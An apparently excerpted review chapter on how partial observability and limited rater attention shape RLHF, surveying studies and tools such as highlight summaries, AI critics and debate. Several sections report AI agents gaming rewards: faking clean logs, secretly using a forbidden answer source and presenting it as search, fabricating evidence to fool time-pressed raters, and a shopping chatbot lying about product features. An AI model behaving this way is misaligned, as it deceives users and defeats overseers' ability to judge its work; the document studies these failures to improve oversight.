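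The second task involved installing NumPy, a mathematics package, and by default the log recorded only failures. The agent learned to skip the installation when the rater assumed that a log with no failures meant success, but when the rater assumed that the agent had skipped it, the agent learned to print a long log that the rater didn't want.

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of these four cases. When the software took the rater's beliefs into account, it found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they can't show what real raters believe when they see a clean log, because the researchers chose the beliefs used in the experiments.

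*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour in three small language models. The models answered questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden source containing the correct answers. They used it on less than 1% of questions before training, and on more than 99% after training that rewarded only task success. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. They sometimes presented the forbidden information as the result of an ordinary search.

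The researchers planted the shortcut and used an automatic score instead of a human rater. In the same study, training also didn't consistently increase deception in a role-playing task. The result shows how completely an agent can come to rely on a hidden shortcut that works, but it doesn't show how often an agent will find one.

### Raters who run out of time

A fact can be available to raters and still be out of sight in practice if they don't have time to look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human raters on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had the story, but only three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other task, a model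 wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

The 35 raters on the first task were native English speakers with experience of similar reading tasks, and the 10 on the second were students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

These raters did not train the models. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, which predict human ratings. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

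| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, the raters did worse than chance.

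The raters tried as hard after RLHF as before. On the story questions they used their full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer afterwards and wrote slightly more tests. The decline in accuracy was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the setting.

Raters' comments and the answers themselves suggest that the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs also seemed harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. A faulty program from the untrained model passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

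### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since questioned how well these results apply to normal RLHF. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model that answered the questions was given only about the first 482 tokens of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer to about 86% to 88% of questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

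They then reran the version with general chatbot preferences. This time they gave the full story to both the reward model and the answering model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, it also no longer showed the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern.

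Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human raters. They did not retrain the programming model either, though they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to treating this experiment as a measure of how much ordinary RLHF does so.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text.

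That defence changes what the experiment shows. A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of partial observability, like a rater who doesn't read it. The original results are therefore decent evidence that a model trained by such a judge can go on to fool people who have the story but little time, though they are weak evidence about training in which the judge can check the answer. The rerun suggests that giving the missing text to both the judge and the model can make honest work the easier way to earn reward, as supporters of the fourth view would expect.

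### Ratings given after the consequences

Even a rater who sees everything the agent did may not know the results. If a chatbot recommends a television, a customer who rates the conversation straight away has to guess whether the television will be any good, and the chatbot has influenced that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings reward chatbots for raising people's expectations. They propose collecting the rating after the customer learns the outcome.

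Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for training data would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a second AI model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this outcome before giving a rating. The second model can determine the facts about the product without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't change those facts by what it says.

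They tested this mainly in a simulated shop with three products in each scenario. The chatbot could see every product's features, but customers had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the requirement. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

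A large language model played both the customer and the rater during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while customers' actual scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When ratings came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and actual scores rose together, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

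Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to do. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
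| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought, so their immediate ratings couldn't show which chatbot had helped them and which had left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The same people changed their ratings after learning this one fact, which is good evidence that they knew too little when they first rated the chatbots. The study also sensibly collected the first rating before people knew the outcome, so outcome bias couldn't affect it.

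At the second rating, people who had bought nothing still had no new information, so they would not have marked down a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. Buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, but apparently not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. Raters need to know what the alternatives would have led to as well as what happened.

Ratings based on outcomes may be especially useful against chatbots that mislead people without lying. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the same kind of shop and measured how much different tactics harmed people's decisions. Before RLHF, paltering (misleading people with carefully selected true statements) did about as much harm as making unverified claims, but it became more harmful afterwards. A rater who learned that the customer had bought the wrong television would know that something had gone wrong, even if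 checking each of the chatbot's statements turned up nothing false.

### When the simulated consequences are wrong

The simulation may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to make them worse. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, where a more convincing lie leads directly to a higher score.

But a chatbot can still benefit from mistakes that it didn't cause. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. If it lies, the customer buys a television and the score should be −1. Now suppose the simulation sometimes wrongly reports that the television has 8K resolution, which makes the score 1. If this happens 20% of the time, lying scores −0.6 on average, so honesty still scores higher. If it happens 60% of the time,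 lying scores 0.2 on average and training will favour it.

The chatbot can steer customers towards whatever the simulation overrates, even though it can't influence the simulation itself. Occasional random mistakes should do little harm. A simulation that is consistently too optimistic about one kind of product is more dangerous, because the chatbot can learn to recommend that product to everyone. A developer could look for this by noting which recommendations become more common during training and checking a sample of them against real outcomes.

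In the shop, this risk was small because each product had a fixed list of features, so it either met the requirement or did not. It is much harder to simulate what will happen to a company that follows an agent's advice for a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

### Learning from real consequences

Real outcomes avoid the simulation's mistakes, and raters can also learn from them how far to trust an agent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to AI assistants that had been helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two in earlier conversations. When 128 participants received no feedback after each conversation, all three kinds of assistant ended up highly persuasive. An assistant's record mattered more in an earlier experiment, in which participants received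 feedback.

Feedback didn't make people good at spotting false claims. At the end of both experiments, the assistants were no more persuasive when arguing for something true than for something false. People had learned which assistants to trust, but not how to check what they said. Few studies give people such feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only 6 of which told participants how their decisions turned out.

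Seeing later events can also change which steps a rater gives credit for. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI model scored the steps an agent took to heat a mug. It gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20 when it saw only the run up to that point, 0.66 when it also saw the agent heat the mug, and 0.76 when it saw the whole run. Human raters may also undervalue preparatory steps when a clip ends too early, though this experiment did not test people.

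Real outcomes have their own disadvantages. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes the feedback available for programming agents at work, where a developer may learn only that a colleague eventually approved the agent's changes. The approval comes late and applies to the whole job, so it doesn't show which of the agent's steps deserve credit. A reviewer can also approve code that contains a hidden fault, so the value of a real outcome as evidence depends on how well the work was checked.

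Someone has to go back through the record to find out which steps caused a result. The raters for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark based on agents that use computers, read every screenshot, action and piece of written reasoning before deciding whether a run had succeeded. Three people judged each run independently, and the work took about 800 hours, including reviews of disagreements and a second check of the hardest cases. Few developers could do this for every run they train on, and a rater who has the whole record can still miss a crucial line.

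## Helping raters through the record

The fifth view is that raters lack attention more than anything else. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording of someone designing a logo. The instruction is to draw a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it exactly as requested. Nearly every screenshot looks right, so a rater who has all of them can still approve the result.

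More footage would only make this mistake harder to find. Supporters of this view would instead pick out the important moments, mark differences between runs, point out possible faults, or split the checking into smaller jobs. Of the five views, this one is closest to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people can't fully check unaided. Most of the help comes from software, often another AI, so it can also mislead the rater.

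### Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarise an agent the way a television programme summarises a football match. Their software runs the agent many times and keeps the moments at which its decision mattered most. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

As before, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total expected if the agent takes action $a$ first, but here the agent estimates it itself. Suppose the delivery van earns 50 for arriving and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. On an empty street, its best move leads to a total of 44 and its worst to 42, so the importance is 2. Next to a sheep, the best move still leads to 44 but the worst leads to −50, so the importance is 94. The summary will show the van near the sheep and leave out the empty street.

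The software adds the steps just before and after each chosen moment to give viewers context. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This stops five nearly identical escapes from filling the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the method on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched five-clip summaries of two agents at a time and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one. For comparison, they saw summaries made from the agent's first five clips or from five random clips.

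With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with the first clips. These increases would raise a 50% chance of being right to 70% and 92%, respectively. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second experiment with 48 people confirmed it. There, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with the variant.

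The first clips did so badly because the best agent took more risks early in the game, so people who saw only those clips thought it was about to lose. A rater who watches a long run from the beginning and stops when their time runs out could make the same mistake.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's own estimates. If the van has never learned that hitting a sheep is bad, it will estimate similar totals for hitting and avoiding the sheep, and the summary may leave out the moment before the collision. Amir and Amir recognise that poor agents may overlook states that people consider important, and suggest combining estimates from several agents.

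Viewers are also bad at noticing what a summary lacks. In the first experiment, on the pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, people were no more confident with one than the other. Amir and Amir suspect people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

A single clip can also have too much influence. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) had people compare agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of the best agent apparently included a clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs. Some viewers called the agent indecisive and preferred a weaker one, although the best agent's average score was at least twice any other's.

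Amitai and Amir's own method, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which two agents would act differently. It lets both continue from there for a few steps and shows the two continuations together. It ranks the disagreements by how far apart the agents end up:

$$\text{importance} = \left|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\right|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states that the two agents reach, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, once these are on the same scale. If two cars overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is zero.

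In an experiment with 74 people, those who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries picked the better Frogger agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, for all three pairs of agents. The method suits pairwise comparison because both agents start from the same situation. This also removes the difference in starting points that complicates regret and bootstrapped return. In a second study, 45 people had to describe how two simulated drivers differed, and DISAGREEMENTS had no clear advantage.

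Both kinds of summary can make rare moments look common, just like the examples chosen to explain a self-driving car's goal. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### Marking where two runs differ

Even with well-chosen clips, raters can look at the wrong things. Before designing the *FARPLS* rating screen, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table into a bin. One missed a small collision. Another penalised the robot for knocking cans over, then changed his criteria partway through after seeing it pick up a fallen can. A third called the work "incredibly tedious".

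The new screen has buttons that jump to key frames, such as each collision or the moment when the arm releases the can. Charts show each run's most unusual feature, such as how close the can came to the edge of the table, and compare it with the other runs. Some of these features, such as contact force, are invisible in the video. The software shows pairs of very different runs first, so that raters can settle on their criteria early. About every ten questions, it repeats an earlier pair, then praises raters who give the same answer again and suggests a rest to those who don't.

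Lyu and colleagues had 42 people each judge 105 pairs, plus ten repeats. Half of them used FARPLS, and the rest used a plain screen with two videos.

| Result | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total rating time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Support for spotting important features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 |
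| Feeling of overlooking details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The extra information made raters more consistent, but they took 39% longer. It did not significantly change their mental effort or their feeling of overlooking details.

Whether the added consistency justifies the extra time depends on why raters are inconsistent. Suppose each rater has a settled preference about every pair and departs from it at random. Giving the same answer 79% of the time then implies that each answer matches the preference 88% of the time, and the 89% reached with FARPLS implies a match 94% of the time. An answer given with FARPLS therefore carries about 44% more information about the preference, but it takes 39% longer, so an hour of rating yields roughly the same amount of information with either screen.

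Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the experiment had no correct answers to check against. A rater who always rejects the run with the more unusual chart will be consistent, even when the unusual feature is harmless. The messages may have raised consistency by praising it, and the early pairs may have been easier to judge the same way twice. Lyu and colleagues tested all these features together, so the results don't show how much the key frames or charts contributed.

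### Written critiques and when raters defer to them

Raters can use key frames to find where to look and critiques to see what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues proposed having language models criticise their own answers in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues developed a specialised critic called CriticGPT in 2024. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it could not outperform the critic alone. They also mention a trade-off between how comprehensive its critiques were and how often it invented problems.

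False alarms are a serious problem when most work is sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain a serious fault, and a critic flags 90% of the faulty records and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 45 faulty records and 190 sound ones, so only about 19% of its warnings will be correct. Raters will reject a lot of sound work if they believe every warning, and will miss real faults if they get used to ignoring them.

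Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's assessment help raters. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, and produced an explanation, a verdict and a confidence rating. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone.

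On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was 60.5% accurate, while a majority vote of unaided people was 71.3% accurate. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then ran ten experiments with about 72 people each, showing each group a different part of the AI's work. On the 280 hard sentences, individuals scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% when they saw only the search results and quotations. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

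The AI's verdicts and reasoning had a large effect in both directions. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict scored about 85%, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Raters who saw only the evidence improved less when the AI was right, to 79%, but its mistakes didn't harm them, perhaps because the quotations it provides can be useful even when its verdict is wrong.

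Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers took a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. But the evidence no longer helped once raters had practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the AI's full assessment, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the hard sentences than unaided raters. Developers should keep comparing assisted and unaided raters, because assistance that helps new raters can make experienced ones less accurate.

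Sharing one critique among several raters can also make them agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, a small feasibility study from 2026, reports that four people given the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, and the raters may have agreed more closely because the critique was good. But if the critique pulled them towards its own opinion, their closer agreement would make the average rating look more reliable than it was.

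### Dividing the task

Another way to save attention is to give each rater a small part of the problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a language model, GPT-5-mini, break each question into about nine smaller ones on average. The model answered those it was confident about and passed the rest, about a fifth, to people. It then combined all the answers into a final verdict.

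They tested this on questions that the model found hard, taken from eight collections. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult academic questions) and 10 on questions that required a web search. It fell by 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The whole test had only 122 questions, so the result for each collection is based on very few questions.

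The gain on long texts is probably weak evidence about human raters. The model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions in that collection to people, so most of the improvement must have come from its own answers or from how it combined them.

Dividing the task failed to improve accuracy on three datasets about deception because none of the parts involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote questions about gardening.

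Raters who each check only part of an agent's record could miss a problem that spans several steps, even if they are asked sensible questions. Suppose an agent copies a customer list to a temporary folder and, 60 steps later, attaches everything in that folder to an email. Raters who see only one of these steps may find it harmless, so someone has to follow the file from one step to the other. Dividing the record by requirement (such as "Did any customer data leave the company?") would be safer here than dividing it by time, but somebody has to think of the requirement first.

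Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy on the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right, but the 5-point rise when it was wrong was not significant. They also tended to accept the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct.

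### Two AIs on opposite sides

Debate is meant to keep raters from simply accepting one AI's opinion. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The hope is that each will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only needs to follow the dispute rather than find every mistake alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

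The most recent results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Participants picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

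| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate were statistically significant, but the individual judges started below 50%, the score they would get by guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. If the debate had merely confused the judges into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

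The better test is how far the final score exceeds chance. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If all 92 were guessing, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. The weighted vote gives somewhat stronger evidence that debates can lead people to the truth. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say the benefit carried over, but the change was not statistically significant.

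An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gain. Debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was much smaller among sceptics (4.7%), who probably had more to correct, than among people who already held mainstream beliefs (15.2%).

Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, but real AI systems are usually right more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions on which a model was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was correct most but not all of the time. Before talking to the model, half of the 192 participants read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

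Someone who always agreed with that model would score 75%, more than the 65.3% that Carro and colleagues' human judges reached with a weighted vote. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. A rater can score well by always agreeing with the AI and never catch a mistake. How often raters reject wrong answers, and how often they reject right ones, matters more for training and safety. By these measures, Recchia and colleagues' result is more favourable to two-sided arguments than it first appears.

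Letting people look for evidence themselves does not always help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Jain and colleagues included a short debate in their fact-checking study, showing raters one complete assessment that called the sentence accurate and another that called it inaccurate. The debate avoided the harm a single assessment did when it was wrong, but it also removed the benefit of one that was right. Raters who saw only the evidence did significantly better than those who saw the debate. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate. Two long arguments also take more attention to read than a few quotations, which is a disadvantage if raters are short of attention.

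### What tools did for automated judges

If finding the right evidence is the main difficulty, a judge that can search a record should do better than one that must read it all at once. Lù and colleagues tested this with AI judges on recordings of people using computers, typically 121 steps long. For each task, the recorders wrote two similar instructions and carried out both. The researchers then swapped the recordings to get examples of competent work that didn't follow the instruction.

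Each judge had to say whether a recording satisfied its instruction. Some received up to 300 screenshots and actions in a single request. Others worked as agents, using tools to search the record and open individual screenshots. The scores below come from the 528 hardest examples and give equal weight to accepting good work and rejecting bad work, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Whole record at once | With tools |
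|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Of the eight models tested both ways, four did better with tools and four did worse. GPT-5.5 with tools had the highest score, so tools can be very useful to a judge that uses them well. But switching to tools also changed how the software selected screenshots and managed the model's memory, so the experiment can't show that choosing the evidence caused the differences in score.

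The numbers for people are likely to differ. A language model can take in 300 screenshots in one request, whereas a person may get bored and stop looking after 30, so people may need search tools more. They can also be worse at using them, especially if they don't know what to search for. Like a model, a human rater probably needs both to find the relevant screenshot and to recognise that it breaks the instruction. For example, searching for "triangle" won't help a rater who has forgotten that the logo needed one.

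When the researchers removed the instruction in a further test, Qwen 3.6 27B approved 98.9% of the recordings, whether or not they matched the original request. Helping raters with the record can't make up for leaving out the assigned task.

### The objection that whoever selects the evidence steers the verdict

A helper that decides what raters see can strongly influence what they conclude. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments with human advisers and human judges, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An AI helper could obscure evidence unintentionally, through bias or incompetence. If it consistently overlooks one kind of fault, every rater who depends on it will overlook that fault too, so adding more raters won't reveal the problem.

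But raters without a helper still see a selection if they have time for only part of a record, and the Ms. Pac-Man experiment showed how misleading the first few clips can be. Random selection is fairer but often misses rare faults. If a fault appears in one of 120 screenshots, a random sample of five will include it about 4% of the time. The practical problem is limiting the helper's influence while keeping most of its benefit.

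The fact-checking results suggest letting the helper choose evidence but hiding its verdict from the rater, at least at first. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Raters could therefore record a verdict from the evidence, then see the critique and decide whether to change it. If the software stores both answers, the developer can measure how often the critique changes a verdict and whether those changes are improvements.

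Raters should also be able to open the rest of the record, and seeing a few random moments alongside the selected ones would give them some idea of what the helper left out. Using two helpers with opposite aims offers more protection, since each would tend to show what the other leaves out. This works only if the two don't miss the same things, which is a concern when both are copies of one model.

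Developers can test a helper by giving it records with known faults. Lù and colleagues' method of swapping similar instructions is an easy way to make such records, because the developer knows which requirement the recording fails to meet and can check whether the helper's selection shows it. Some raters would also have to read a random sample of complete records without the helper, to find faults that nobody thought to plant. These checks need to continue throughout training, because an agent that learns from assisted ratings gains from any fault the helper misses. A helper that was reliable at the start may therefore become less reliable as the agent's behaviour changes.

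## What raters believe about the environment, the agent and the purpose of rating

The five views differ on whether background knowledge changes ratings enough to be worth providing. Christiano and colleagues gave most raters a sentence or two about the task and used the rest of the raters' time for comparisons. That is sensible if raters would answer much the same whatever they knew. Otherwise, each answer mixes what the rater wants with what they believe.

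Raters can be wrong about how the environment works, what the agent can do, or what their ratings are for. Researchers have studied each kind of mistake by giving people different information about the same task.

### Telling people that the ground is slippery

An environment's dynamics are how it responds to actions, such as whether a car skids when it brakes. The best test of beliefs about dynamics comes from Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026). They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help an elf called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie across a grid with 12 to 25 holes. Every participant had the same goal, to get Elfie to the cookie without falling.

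The researchers randomly gave each participant maps showing either dry grass or ice and snow. Later they announced that they had "more information" and gave each participant one of two messages, again at random. One said the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe. The other said the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Some participants therefore saw ice on the map but read that the ground was stable.

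Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge, and gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, as raters do in RLHF. In another they corrected a planned route by dragging parts of it elsewhere. In the last they placed obstacles to stop Elfie and make her plan again. The researchers scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground, so a higher score meant more caution.

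Participants never saw Elfie walk. If they had, they could have learned whether the ground was slippery, and the two groups' beliefs would have become more similar.

### How much of the change came from beliefs

People who read that the ground was safe gave less cautious feedback. This could be because they believed it or guessed what the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the part of the effect that passed through people's beliefs from the rest.

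The calculation first measures how far the message moved people's estimates of the risk. It then measures how much more cautious the feedback was from people with higher estimates, comparing only people who had read the same message. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the message's effect that came from changing people's estimates. The rest is the direct effect. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

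| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" message on the believed risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution for each unit of believed risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Neither interval includes zero, so beliefs very probably explain some of the effect. They account for a little over half of the total effect on the grass maps and about a third on the ice maps. The total effect is large, at about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. If we picked one person at random from each message group, the one who had read the warning would be more cautious about three times in four.

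The total effect is more certain than how much of it came through belief, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but couldn't assign the beliefs. A timid person might both expect Elfie to slip and choose wide detours, which would make belief look more influential than it is. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's estimates and routes from before the message. But belief may have had more influence than the figures suggest, because a single question with five possible answers measures belief crudely, and any belief it missed would count as part of the direct effect. The direct effect may also include some obedience, though the messages described the ground and did not tell anyone which route to choose.

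The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the three games, so a developer who suspects that raters misunderstand the environment can't expect to fix this by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

If raters reject a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the usual software will treat their choice as a preference for long routes. Bootstrapped return can in theory separate such beliefs from the raters' goals.

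This experiment probably overstates how much raters' beliefs vary in practice. The grid was simple, and the two messages were blunt and contradicted each other, whereas real misconceptions are often subtler. Most raters also see the agent act, which gives them a chance to correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching is always enough, because a nervous rater who stops the agent at every edge will never find out that the edges are safe.

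### Why a clumsy driver should take the long road

Beliefs about the agent's ability can change the right answer even when the rater understands the environment perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues describe a choice between a short road along a cliff and a long one inland. Suppose the rewards are those from Elfie's game: −1 for each move, +10 for arriving and −100 for falling. Suppose also that the cliff road takes four moves and the inland road eight, and that the car can fall only at the last bend of the cliff road.

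A car that never falls earns $10 - 4 = 6$ on the cliff road and $10 - 8 = 2$ inland. If it falls with probability $q$, the cliff road is worth

$$-4 + 10(1-q) - 100q = 6 - 110q$$

| Chance of falling | Cliff road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 3.6% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | −5.0 | 2.0 |

A rater who wants the car to arrive quickly and undamaged should therefore choose the cliff road if the car falls 1% of the time and, with the same values, the inland road if it falls 10% of the time. According to the standard formula, a rater who knows about the 10% risk picks the inland road 99.9% of the time, while one who thinks the car is flawless picks the cliff road 98% of the time.

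Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, which scores an action by what would follow if the agent then behaved as the rater expects. Regret instead assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the action.

They also prove a limit on the damage. If the rater's beliefs differ from the ideal ones by an amount $\delta$, measured in reward, the trained agent loses at most

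$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because a loss of $\delta$ at every step, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, adds up to $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this maximum is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. False beliefs can therefore do more damage when rewards far in the future count for more, although an agent may lose much less than the maximum.

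Whether overrating or underrating an agent is worse depends on the task. In the example of the two roads, overrating a car that falls 10% of the time loses 7 points, while thinking that a flawless car falls that often loses 4. In the simulated grid with cliffs, underrating the flawless agent did serious harm, while overrating a slightly clumsy one even helped. The beliefs that train the best agent therefore aren't always true.

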